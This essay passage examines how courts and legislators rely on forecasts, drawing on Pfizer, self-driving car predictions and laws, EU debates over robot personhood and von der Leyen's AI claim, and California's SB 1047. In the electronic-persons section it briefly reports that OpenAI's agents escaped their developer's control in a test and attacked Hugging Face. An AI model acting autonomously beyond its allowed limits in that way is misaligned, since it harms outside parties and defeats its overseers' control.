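If courts treat companies' warnings as evidence that a harm was foreseeable, companies may publish fewer of them, and legislators would lose some of their best-informed forecasts. Staying silent gives a company little protection when competitors and academics are publishing the same warnings, because foreseeability depends on what a reasonable developer should have known. It may protect the company more when the warnings are based on unreleased systems, because outsiders cannot make them.

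### Hypothetical risks in European Union law

The precautionary principle in European Union (EU) law is more favourable to acting early. Under it, lack of scientific certainty need not delay protection against a serious risk. The EU treaties name the principle as a basis of environmental policy, and EU courts have extended it to public health. *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), decided by what was then the Court of First Instance, sets the principle's lower limit.

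Pfizer made virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers fed to animals to speed their growth. In 1998 the EU Council, which represents the member states' governments, withdrew approval for it and three similar products. The Council feared that bacteria in animals would become resistant, pass the resistance to bacteria in people, and leave doctors without a treatment. The EU's own scientific committee on animal nutrition had advised that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health. Pfizer argued that the Council was acting on a guess.

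The court, which intervenes only for a manifest error, ruled for the Council. It held that the institutions may not act on a purely hypothetical risk founded on "mere conjecture", but need not wait for conclusive proof. The risk must be adequately backed by the scientific data available when they act. Scientists first assess the risk, and political authorities then decide how much of it society should accept. Those authorities may depart from their scientists' advice if they give reasons of comparable scientific quality. The Council had done so by drawing on other parts of the committee's report and on other research.

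*Pfizer* therefore limits precaution, but the limit can require little evidence. If the same standard were applied to AI, a test in which a model breaks into a simulated company network would count as scientific data about a cyber risk. A detailed story about the year 2030, with no measurements behind it, would look more like conjecture. Expert surveys are harder to classify. They are careful data about what experts believe, and a court would have to decide whether those beliefs are evidence about a machine that has not been built.

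The standards compare as follows. They differ in what someone must show as well as in how firmly.

| Who relies on the prediction | What they must show | How strongly |
|---|---|---|
| A party calling an expert in US federal court (Rule 702, *Daubert*) | Enough data, a reliable method and a reliable application of it | More likely than not, for the method and not the predicted event |
| A US legislature making ordinary economic rules (*Beach*) | Any rational ground | Very weakly; speculation is enough |
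| A US legislature burdening speech without regard to content (*Turner*, *TikTok*) | A reasonable inference from substantial evidence | Moderately, with deference |
| A US legislature restricting speech for its content (*Brown*) | An actual problem and a direct causal link | Very strongly; ambiguous proof fails |
| Most US agencies (*Baltimore Gas*, *State Farm*, *Seven County*) | A reasoned path from the evidence to the prediction | Moderately; least strictly at the frontiers of science |
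| The US workplace safety agency (*Benzene*) | A significant risk at existing levels of exposure | More likely than not |
| The US export control agency (Export Control Reform Act) | That it stayed within its powers and the Constitution | Hardly at all, for the forecast itself |
| A private plaintiff in US federal court who fears a future harm (*Clapper*) | An injury that is certainly impending, or a substantial risk of one | Strongly |
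| A plaintiff suing for negligence after a harm | That a reasonable company would have foreseen this kind of harm | More likely than not, though the harm itself may have been improbable |
| An EU institution taking precautions (*Pfizer*) | A risk backed by the scientific data of the time | Moderately; proof is unnecessary but conjecture fails |

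## Transport law and the forecasts of self-driving cars

Many of the dates that companies and governments set for self-driving cars have passed, so it is possible to see what became of the laws and decisions that relied on them. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said at the September 2012 signing of a California law on testing the cars that people could "count on one hand the number of years" before they would experience the technology, according to Mountain View Voice's *Governor visits Google signs bill to OK driverless cars* (2012). Ford intended to have a car with no steering wheel or pedals carrying ride-hailing passengers by 2021, as Durbin reported in *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021* (2016). In its November 2017 budget, the British government aimed to have fully self-driving cars on the country's roads by 2021. Elon Musk told Tesla's investors in April 2019 that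 the company would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year.

| Who and when | Forecast | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2012 | The public can experience a self-driving car | 2017 | Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in October 2020 |
| Ford, 2016 | Ride-hailing cars with no steering wheel or pedals | 2021 | No service; Argo AI, the developer Ford had backed, closed in 2022 |
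| British government, 2017 | Fully self-driving cars on British roads | 2021 | None by the deadline; Parliament passed a law to authorise them in 2024 |
| Tesla, 2019 | More than a million robotaxis | 2020 | A small service began in Austin in June 2025, with a Tesla employee in each car |

These forecasts were too early, whereas Todd found that recent predictions about AI benchmarks were too late. Brin's forecast is hard to score because a passenger sitting behind an engineer also "experiences" a self-driving car, and Waymo was carrying such passengers by 2017. The companies also had an interest in making the technology sound close to ready. Google had lobbied for the law that Brin was celebrating, as Chea noted in *California governor signs driverless cars bill* (2012).

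Self-driving cars did arrive, but in a narrower form than Tesla's investors had heard about. For now they are mostly taxi fleets that companies run in chosen areas. By September 2026 Waymo served 14 cities, according to Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. Its customers in California took a record 1,528,823 driverless rides that month, according to state data cited by Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Tesla's two-seat Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, carries passengers in some American cities, according to Digital Journal's *Tesla opens Cybercab sales to 'select customers'* (2026). But Dow (2026) argued in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering* that a private buyer would not be able to use one at all.

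### Rail and buses in Pinellas County

In November 2014, voters in Pinellas County, Florida, voted on Greenlight Pinellas, a plan to pay for public transport with a one-cent sales tax. The plan included more buses and a 24-mile light rail line between Clearwater and St. Petersburg, and would have cost $2.2 billion to build (Fabrizio, 2014, *Fact, fiction fly as Greenlight Pinellas transit debate hits stretch run*). Jeff Brandes, a Republican state senator who had introduced Florida's law on testing driverless cars, compared the plan to designing the pony express in the age of the telegraph. In *Are Trains and Self-Driving Cars Headed for a (Political) Collision?*, Morris quoted Brandes's forecast that technology would transform mass transit "within 15 or 20 years", just as the rail line would be opening.

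This argument is stronger than most arguments from forecasts because it gives a date, and the date matches the lead time of the project. Anyone deciding whether to build a railway for the 2030s has to guess how people will travel then.

Critics of the argument mostly disputed that the arrival of driverless cars was a reason to reject public transit. In *About Greenlight Pinellas*, a letter to a local paper, a resident named Lupo (2014) wrote that a driverless car takes up as much room in a traffic jam as any other. Sven Beiker, who ran Stanford's automotive research centre, told Morris that the most practical future was one in which the cars took passengers to trains and buses. He also put fully autonomous highway driving more than 15 years away. Streetsblog USA's *Tampa Republican vote down transit because driverless cars are coming* (2014) called the argument an old tactic, since opponents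 of light rail had promised "personal rapid transit" instead for decades.

Voters rejected the plan by 62% to 38%, though the forecast probably did not decide the result. Morris thought the tax had mattered far more in the debate, and a leader of the opposition read the vote as a mandate against new taxes and light rail, according to *Voters Halt Greenlight Pinellas* (Watts, 2014). But Reason's *Self-Driving Cars Are Coming Fast* applied the argument about self-driving cars to Amtrak and California's high-speed railway as well.

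Brandes's window runs from 2029 to 2034, and he may well be right about the capability. According to Waymo's *From the road* (2026), the company opened its service in Tampa, across the bay from Pinellas, to anyone with its app in October 2026. Even so, the cars may not be able to replace a railway. Hubbard found that Waymo's cars carry no passenger for nearly half the miles they drive in California, which supports Lupo's complaint about road space.

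The plan also combined trains and buses, which have very different lead times. It would have increased bus service by 65%, and a county can buy buses in a few years. A forecast about the 2030s was a reason to hesitate over the trains, but anyone who voted against the buses because of it gave up roughly a decade of better service before the first public robotaxi reached Tampa. Brandes himself preferred rapid buses to rail, and the county opened its first rapid bus line in 2022.

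### The SELF DRIVE Act

The SELF DRIVE Act, which Congress considered in 2017, would have stopped states from regulating the design, construction or performance of automated vehicles unless their rules were identical to federal ones. It would also have let manufacturers sell many more cars that did not meet safety standards written with human drivers in mind. The limit on exemptions for a new safety feature was 2,500 cars a year. The bill would have allowed each manufacturer 25,000 exempt cars in the first year, 50,000 in the second and 100,000 in each of the next two.

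The allowance therefore rose on a fixed schedule. A manufacturer had to show when it applied that its cars were at least as safe as ordinary ones, but the later increases did not depend on how the cars had performed. The bill required companies to submit safety assessments but barred the Transportation Secretary from making deployment wait for a review of them.

The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's report on the bill, *Safely Ensuring Lives Future Deployment and Research in Vehicle Evolution Act* (2017), is dated September 5 and puts commercial deployment "years in the future". When the House debated the bill the next day, Fred Upton of Michigan said, "The future of the automobile is here," and Yvette Clarke of New York agreed that the cars "are here now", according to the Congressional Record's *Safely Ensuring Lives Future Deployment and Research in Vehicle Evolution Act* (2017).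 Forecasts are rarely restated as claims about the present so quickly. Frank Pallone of New Jersey did say that the cars would not come all at once. The House passed the bill by voice vote.

A distant forecast could also support the bill, however. At a hearing that June, the carmakers' lobbyist Mitch Bainwol cited a forecast by Moody's that self-driving cars would not be ubiquitous until 2055, and concluded that it was the right time to legislate. The two are consistent if the worry is how long it would take to prepare. Bainwol argued that exempt cars would generate the data regulators needed to write new standards, and that states were meanwhile creating a patchwork of rules. According to the committee's report, for example, North Carolina required a self-driving car to stow its steering wheel out of the occupant's reach, while New York required drivers to keep a hand on the wheel.

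The claimed safety benefit had weaker support. Robert Latta, who managed the bill, told the House that human errors or decisions caused 94% of accidents, and the committee's report applied the same figure to deaths. The figure came from a survey of crashes by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety agency. The survey recorded the last failure before each crash, and the agency warned against treating that failure as the cause. Even taken at face value, 94% is the share of crashes in which a person erred, and a computer would avoid some of those crashes but make errors of its own.

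The R Street Institute (2017), a free-market think tank, concluded that every day without safe deployment meant more preventable deaths. The bill's limits on exempt cars allow a rough estimate of how many. A manufacturer that used its whole allowance would have had 275,000 exempt cars on the road after four years, about one in a thousand of America's roughly 270 million vehicles. If those cars drove average distances and prevented their entire share of the roughly 40,000 road deaths a year, they would save about 40 lives annually. Ten such manufacturers would save about 400. But no company had a car ready to sell in those numbers, and Waymo did not need the exemptions because it kept the steering wheels in its cars. The bill's failure therefore probably led to few additional deaths in the first years, though it may later have done more harm to companies designing cars without controls.

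Jan Schakowsky of Illinois, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, raised a different objection at the June hearing, which is recorded in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Self-Driving Vehicle Legislation* (2017). She said that some of the carmakers pressing hardest for the bill had been the slowest to make automatic emergency braking standard, although it was already saving lives. This is Nordmann's point about scarce attention, applied to a specific neglected device.

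The Senate's version, the AV START Act, ran short of floor time in 2017 and met objections when its sponsor tried for a quick vote, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicle Bills Stuck in Park Until 2018* (2017). In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. By April at least five senators had serious concerns about the bill, according to Automotive Fleet's *Autonomous Vehicle Bill Stalled in Senate* (2018). Bloomberg Government's *Driverless Cars Stall in Congress as Trial Lawyers Drop Support* describes how a later dispute with trial lawyers over arbitration and state-law claims further reduced support. In December the bill's co-author John Thune said it was dead. *Senate Bill to Regulate Self-Driving Cars Dead for Now* (Dodge, 2018) lists the unresolved objections as privacy, safety and federal preemption (the override of state law).

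The other side did raise timing. Cathy Chase, who led a road safety group, pointed out that car executives admitted they were years from being ready, and asked why the Senate should hurry. She and Bainwol could still have disagreed about the bill even if they had agreed on all the dates.

### Britain's missed date

Britain had missed a smaller target before 2021. Morris reported in 2014 that a network of driverless pods would open in Milton Keynes by 2017, but the town got trials instead. The national aim helped justify the government's decision in 2018 to ask the Law Commissions, the official bodies that propose legal reform, to review driving law. They reported in January 2022, after the deadline. Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024, and ministers announced that self-driving vehicles could be on the roads by 2026. The next government planned for small commercial pilots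 to begin in spring 2026 and for the whole Act to take effect in the second half of 2027.

The statute does not depend on any of these dates. A vehicle needs authorisation, which it can get only if it can drive itself safely and legally. The government must write safety principles that hold such vehicles to at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver. If no vehicle passes before 2035, the Act will go unused until then, but it will not have let an unsafe car onto the road. The missed target somewhat reduced the government's credibility but had little effect on the law.

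### California's staged permits

California's 2012 law on self-driving cars set a deadline for safety rules but not for the technology. It required the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to produce the rules by 2015 and required a licensed driver behind the wheel in the meantime, according to McAlarney's *Who's Behind the Wheel?* (2012). The department issued rules for testing with a driver in 2014 and finished those for cars without one in 2018.

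In California, a company first tests with a trained driver ready to take over. It can then apply to test with nobody at the wheel, and after that to offer the cars to the public. At each stage it must give the Department of Motor Vehicles evidence that the cars can handle the conditions in which it wants to use them. The California Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge them. The permits work as a capability trigger, because the law allows a company to do more once it has shown what its cars can do, rather than on a set date.

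The three-year delay in California's driverless rules did little to hold back the cars, since Waymo did not obtain the first permit to test without a driver until October 2018. The later permit stages may have held them back more. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, but the commission did not let it charge for driverless rides in San Francisco until August 2023. The permits account for at most that gap of almost three years, because San Francisco is also a harder place to drive.

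In October 2023 a car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, struck a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her along the street. California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks, and General Motors stopped funding the service the following year. Waymo kept expanding, and in August 2026 it won approval to add Sacramento and San Diego and to cover more of the Bay Area and Los Angeles (Sinkewicz, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*, 2026).

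Then, in November, the DMV banned Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars had driven into construction zones. The department called this "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Popa, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*, 2026). Waymo suspended freeway driving across the country (Digital Journal, *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban*, 2026). A regulator can narrow a performance-based permit as well as expand it, and here the DMV could withdraw permission for freeway driving alone.

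California might have lacked that power under the SELF DRIVE Act. Waymo could have argued that the DMV was regulating the "performance" of its cars, which the bill reserved to the federal government. The bill preserved state traffic and licensing laws unless they restricted the cars unreasonably. Doris Matsui of California had fought that wording in committee, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *House Energy & Commerce Unanimously Passes AV Bill*, but she told the House that the final version let her state continue to lead. Senator Dianne Feinstein was not persuaded, and Reason quoted her in December 2017 as saying that she did not want "untested autonomous vehicles on the freeways".

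### Whether early law paid off anyway

Defenders of early legislation can argue that the laws drew investment and prepared regulators, even though self-driving cars did not arrive by the forecast dates. The House committee made the argument about investment in advance, writing in its report that companies were watching legislatures as they decided where to spend on research.

The record modestly supports that claim. Google began testing in California in 2009, three years before the state passed its law, and had logged more than 300,000 miles by the day the law was signed. The federal bill failed, but Waymo still reached 14 cities. Florida was among the first states to legalise testing, but Waymo's public service did not get there until 2026. Arizona is the defenders' best example, since it imposed few conditions and got Waymo's first public driverless service, but it is also where the Uber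 car killed someone. Some of the money that the forecasts attracted went to Argo AI and Cruise, which spent billions of dollars without producing a lasting service.

The claim about regulators has better support. California made companies report how their test cars performed, and critics of the Senate bill used new data from the state to argue that the bill gave developers too much leeway, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Self-Driving Car Safety Legislation Stalls in The Senate*. When Cruise's car dragged the pedestrian, the DMV already had a permit it could suspend and staff who knew the company. In Britain, the Act will be fully in operation nine years after the legal review began. If ministers had waited for Waymo's public service in Phoenix before commissioning the review, the same process would have ended in about 2029.

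Regulators could also prepare without early legislation. NHTSA never got the duties that the SELF DRIVE Act would have given it, but in 2021 it used its existing powers to order companies to report crashes involving automated driving.

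## Two contested predictions in European Union policy, 2017 and 2025

Most of the predicted dates for self-driving cars came from companies with cars to sell, and lawmakers adopted them. In the European Union, two institutions made their own predictions about AI, and researchers responded to each with an open letter. In 2017 the European Parliament wrote that AI might surpass human intellect and asked for a study of whether robots should become legal persons. In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission (the EU's executive, which proposes its laws), told a budget conference that AI would approach human reasoning in 2026.

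### Electronic persons

The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) is a non-binding resolution asking the Commission to propose a law on robots, which the Commission may decline to do. The recitals, the "whereas" clauses that give the reasons for a text, open with Frankenstein's monster, the Golem of Prague and the playwright Karel Čapek's robots. This fits Tranter's claim that lawyers take their ideas of the future from fiction. A later recital contains the forecast that "in the long-term, AI could surpass human intellectual capacity".

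The draft that Parliament amended, *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (Delvaux, 2016), placed the possibility "within the space of a few decades" and warned that it might threaten humanity's control over its own creation, and even humanity's survival. Editing usually strengthens a forecast, but Parliament removed both the date and the warning, leaving a forecast that nothing could refute.

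The proposal about legal persons rested on a claim about liability, not on that recital. Parliament reasoned that, under existing rules, a victim can recover damages when the harm traces back to a maker, owner or user who could have foreseen and avoided it. But a robot that learns from its own experience may behave in ways that none of them could foresee. In that case, Parliament wrote, the traditional rules "will not suffice", because they would not identify anyone who had to pay.

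Parliament therefore asked the Commission to study several remedies, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. The last, for "the long run", was to make at least the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Such a robot would be liable in its own right, as a company is, and would presumably pay from insurance or a fund attached to it. Parliament added that for now a human must bear the responsibility. It wanted the law to deal with questions foreseeable within 10 to 15 years, or by 2027 to 2032.

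Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois, had advised against legal personality for robots before Parliament voted. *European civil law rules in robotics*, her study for its legal affairs committee, rejected the idea as unhelpful and inappropriate. When the Commission began drafting its AI strategy, she feared that the idea would be included and wrote an open letter to prevent this. She told SIDO Lyon (2018) that she had modelled the letter on one of Elon Musk's. More than 150 experts had signed by April 2018, according to Euronews (2018), and UP' Magazine later counted 220 signatories.

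They wrote that the proposal rested on "an overvaluation of the actual capabilities of even the most advanced robots", which The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction* quoted in part. They also blamed science fiction, as the RENFORCE Blog (2018) noted, and sensational press reports. They disputed the claim that no one could prove who was liable for a robot's acts. Their criticism was right about the robots of 2018, but it only partly answered Parliament's question, which was about the long run.

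Their legal argument did not depend on how capable robots would become. Defenders of electronic persons often compared them with companies, which are also persons only in law. The signatories replied that a company has human beings behind it who represent and direct it. Electronic personhood might also give manufacturers less reason to make robots safe, because if the robot pays for the damage, its manufacturer might lose no more than it has put into the robot's fund. Another of Parliament's options, limited liability for manufacturers who contributed to a fund, would have had the same effect without creating a new kind of person.

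The EU abandoned the idea of giving autonomous systems legal personality. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, published in April 2018, did not take it up. In 2019 an expert group advising the Commission on liability concluded that legal personality was unnecessary because existing persons could answer for the harm. Parliament itself agreed in a resolution of October 2020. The EU then changed what victims have to prove through a new Product Liability Directive, which covers software, including AI, and lets a court presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. It applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. In 2025 the Commission gave up on a separate directive on AI liability because it did not expect the member states and Parliament to agree on it.

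The capability that Parliament imagined has partly arrived, but electronic personality has not followed. OpenAI's agents acted with a great deal of autonomy when they attacked Hugging Face, and California sued the company. Parliament's definition of a smart robot required "at least a minor physical support", so electronic personality might not have covered the agents anyway. A defendant is easy to find when a company loses control of agents in its own test, but would be harder to find if someone anonymous had released an agent built on a freely downloadable model. A victim in that position might still want the insurance and the compensation fund from Parliament's list, but would get little use from a robot with legal personality and no money.

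### "Already next year"

In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*, von der Leyen (2025) used a prediction about AI to argue for a more flexible EU budget. The EU fixes its budget for seven years at a time, and 90% of the current one was allocated from the start. When governments negotiated it in 2019 and 2020, she said, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year." She argued that it was therefore "simply impossible" to know where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget. She then gave storms and floods as another example.

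Von der Leyen had been more careful three months earlier. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, given in Paris in February 2025, she said, "Some expect models that will approach human reasoning within a year's time." By May she had changed "some" to "we", presenting other people's opinion as the Commission's own expectation. Others then made the prediction sound stronger. MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025) reported her as claiming that AI would "reach" human-level reasoning, and Combs (2025), in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*, described her as talking about superintelligence, which she had not mentioned.

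The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, asked the Commission for the documents behind the sentence. The Commission took about three months to answer, according to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025). It cited its staff's professional knowledge and the scientific literature, and named four people. Three were executives: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI. The fourth was Yoshua Bengio, a University of Montreal professor and winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize.

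On November 10, 2025, the ICCL published an open letter to von der Leyen from 73 scientists in Europe, the UK and North America. They called her statement "unscientific and inaccurate". *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (peberanek, 2025) reproduces an extract in which they attribute the statement to the three executives and call the executives' words "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology rather than empirical evidence". The extract does not mention Bengio, who had no AI product to sell, and leaving him out made the Commission's evidence look worse than it was. The signatories asked her to retract the claim, check companies' marketing in future and seek impartial scientific advice. Within a week, more than 200 people had signed.

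However, Bengio's published views would not have supported "we expect". In the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, which he chaired, he and his colleagues wrote that progress over the coming years might be slow, rapid or extremely rapid. Amodei also hedged in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, writing that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer.

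The ICCL also complained to the European Ombudsman that at least one link in the Commission's answer had come from ChatGPT. RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT* reported the Commission's reply that staff use AI daily, always with human oversight. A page found through ChatGPT can still be reliable, but the link raises the suspicion that somebody looked for sources after the speech. An official could also have used the chatbot to find a page again.

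The Commission defended the speech by narrowing its claim. According to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, a spokesperson said that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI next year, only saying that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested, and that responsible planning meant preparing for different scenarios. The first point is fair, because the speech said "approach", which is weaker than "reach". The rest describes a more cautious speech than the one the President gave, because she announced which scenario to expect, and officials preparing for several do not usually do that.

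### What the claim supported

Von der Leyen's argument in the budget speech would have been nearly as strong if the new date had been wrong. She wanted to show that nobody can plan technology spending seven years ahead, and a forecast that moves by 24 years in half a decade is good evidence for that, even if it changes again. She could have said "some expect" without weakening the argument.

The older date, 2050, also needed a source, but the quoted part of the letter contains no request for one. That date is still in use, since 2050 is the LEAP experts' median year for AGI if it arrives at all. But their definition of AGI is much more demanding than approaching human reasoning, so some of the difference between 2050 and 2026 may come from a change in what people were forecasting.

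In July 2025 the Commission proposed a €2 trillion budget for 2028 to 2034, which von der Leyen called "more flexible" in *Statement by President von der Leyen on the next long-term EU budget*. Euronews (2025) reported that it would merge 52 programmes into 16 and leave a share of the money unallocated. The AI forecast can't have mattered much to this, because the pandemic, the war in Ukraine and the American tariffs had already shown the drawbacks of a rigid budget. A flexible budget also does little harm if the AI forecast is wrong, because the Commission can spend the reserve on something else. It has other drawbacks, for instance that farmers and regions, who receive about two-thirds of EU money, would be less certain of their funding.

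The Commission published the AI Continent plan, its programme for building up European AI, in April 2025. The May speech therefore cannot have been its source, but the plan drew on the same expectation. In it the Commission wrote that the next generation of frontier models was expected to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence", as Shrishak and Birhane (2025) pointed out in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*. Both had endorsed the letter's criticism, and Kris Shrishak works for the ICCL. The plan included very large computing centres, or "gigafactories", and a goal of tripling the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years, which means growth of 17 to 25% a year.

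Money already spent on a data centre cannot be redirected to flood relief if the forecast fails, as an unallocated reserve can. Shrishak and Birhane noted that data centres used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024, and 48% of the electricity in the Dublin and Meath area in 2023. The AI forecast that matters most for this spending is the one about demand for computing. Demand could triple even if AI falls well short of AGI. It could also be lower than expected, even with AI that reasons brilliantly, if the models become cheap to run. Science|Business' *Europe must stop chasing US technology hype cycles* made a version of this last objection when von der Leyen announced €200 billion of AI investment in Paris, weeks after the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown how cheaply it could match expensive American models.

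Some of the spending that Shrishak and Birhane attribute to speculation can be judged without a forecast. The Commission's in-house chatbot, for example, costs about €7 million over three years, and whether it is worth that depends on what it does for staff now.

By June 2026, when the Commission proposed a law for the tripling, von der Leyen was giving a different reason for it. According to Fortune (2026), she said "We cannot afford to depend on others" for the technologies that keep hospitals and energy grids running. The package containing the law targets an estimated €422 billion of investment. Her argument about dependence does not require predicting when AI will reach human-level reasoning, and it is probably the better argument for something that takes so long to build.

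### Whether the prediction came true

Less than four weeks of "next year" remain. The best evidence in von der Leyen's favour comes from mathematics. In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They attacked AI companies for treating famous problems as a benchmark, so they are unlikely promoters of the technology, but they accepted that AI can now solve major problems. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described how OpenAI's AI had proved the Unique Games Conjecture. The result implies that, for many optimisation problems, it is intractable in general to find approximations even slightly better than those the standard methods give. Producing this proof is hard to describe as anything less than reasoning, because according to Dana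 Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, it introduces a completely new construction.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on something closer to an ordinary job. It gave them tasks from its own research work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts, had trouble identifying the important findings and preferred their own output to better work by humans.

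These findings are compatible. A system can try many approaches to a proof and discard the failures because proofs can be checked mechanically, but there is no such check for whether a research report has found the important point. Epoch AI's tasks also come from a single small organisation with high standards, and a model that scores 82% while failing every task is still close to passing.

Von der Leyen's prediction came true as she worded it. AI has approached human reasoning, and in parts of mathematics it has surpassed nearly everyone. Her critics and some reporters read the prediction more strongly, as saying that AI would match human reasoning in general, and that has not happened so far. "Approach" is admittedly an easy standard to meet, and someone could have argued in 2025 that AI already met it. But the signatories called the statement inaccurate as well as unscientific, and they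 were wrong that it was inaccurate.

### A true forecast and a well-supported one

They may still have been right about the evidence, since a forecast made on poor grounds can come true. Careful forecasts can also fail, as when Todd reasoned explicitly from past results to forecast FrontierMath scores and missed by 62 points.

The strength of evidence for a prediction depends on how much more likely the evidence is to appear if the prediction is true than if it is false. Suppose an official in May 2025 thought there was a 20% chance that AI would approach human reasoning in 2026, and that executives who sell AI would predict it 90% of the time if it were coming and 80% of the time if it were not. Hearing them predict it should then raise the official's estimate from 20% to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.64), or about 22%. A test result that would appear 60% of the time if it were coming and 10% of the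 time if it were not would raise the estimate from 20% to 60%.

This part of the letter's complaint is sound. People with a financial interest in a statement are likely to make it whether or not it is true, so a listener learns little from it. How little depends on the 80% figure, which I invented and which the signatories in effect set close to 90%. Executives also see unreleased systems, which is a reason to give their statements more weight. Todd's scoring now suggests that the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic, so their statements deserved more weight than the letter gave them. But Todd published in October 2026, and an official in May 2025 could look up only records like Musk's failed prediction of a million robotaxis.

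Better evidence was available at the time. In March 2025, METR had published data showing that the length of software tasks that models could complete was doubling about every seven months. If the Commission had cited this, it would have had to explain why software tasks stand for human reasoning, but the resulting argument would have been more useful than one about the motives of three executives. CADE, a project on civil society and digital policy, summarised the signatories as saying that no empirical data supported predictions of imminent human-level reasoning (CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims*). Relevant data did exist, so that claim was defensible only if it meant that the data did not yield a date.

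Under the precautionary principle, as in *Pfizer*, EU courts look at the evidence available when the institutions act, so a prediction that later proved correct would not save a measure that lacked evidence at the time. Courts do not review statements in speeches, so the only check on von der Leyen's statement was a request for documents, and the answer arrived after the Commission had proposed its budget. Members of Congress have since gone further by writing executives' statements into the findings of a bill.

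## California's frontier AI bills of 2024 and 2025

California enacted a law on frontier AI models on its second attempt. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote both bills. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, Senate Bill (SB) 1047, on September 29, 2024, partly because he thought it lacked evidence about where AI was heading. On September 29, 2025, he signed the second, SB 53, which requires AI companies to supply some of that evidence.

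### The forecast in SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) forecasts in one legislative finding that, without proper human controls, future AI "may also have the potential" to help people create biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons. The finding gives no date or probability, and it can hardly turn out false because it is hedged with both "may" and "potential".

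In defining which models the bill covered, the Legislature made a riskier prediction, that the dangerous models would be the large, expensive ones. The bill applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations at a cost above $100 million, and to some models that developers made by training those further. According to Mission Local, no model that advanced was known to exist.

From 2027 a state agency would have reset the compute threshold every year, but it could not have changed the $100 million minimum training cost, which would have risen only with inflation. If training with 10<sup>26</sup> operations cost exactly $100 million and the price of computing then halved, the same training would cost $50 million, and the bill would cover only models trained with more than 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The agency could not have prevented this by lowering the compute threshold.

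Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down fully, and publish a safety protocol. Before releasing it, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill banned release if the risk was unreasonable. It also required a yearly outside audit from 2026 and a report to the attorney general within 72 hours of a safety incident.

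An early version of SB 1047 relied more on forecasts. Developers could avoid most duties by determining, before training began, that a model would not have a hazardous capability. By August 2024, legislators had moved the main assessment to the point of release, when developers could test the model itself.

### What supporters and opponents predicted

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for an April hearing, introduced the bill by describing past advances in processing power and data. Supporters outside the Legislature pointed to future risks. In an August letter, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig acknowledged that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain, but called them probable and significant enough to justify safety testing. In September, more than 100 current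 and former employees of AI companies wrote that the most powerful models might "soon" pose severe risks.

Wiener preferred to describe the danger as a present one, telling KQED in 2024 that the bill dealt with "harms that people are trying to perpetrate today" and that none of it was science fiction. But the need for the bill still depended on a forecast that AI would make people much better at things they had already tried, such as building chemical weapons.

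Some opponents denied that forecast. Eight members of Congress from California called the concerns behind the bill "hypothetical" in a letter to Newsom, Mission Local reported, and technology executives called them science fiction. Others predicted that the bill would do harm. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said it would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs "to leave the state", according to Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li predicted in *Fortune* that it would hurt universities, small companies and developers who share their models openly.

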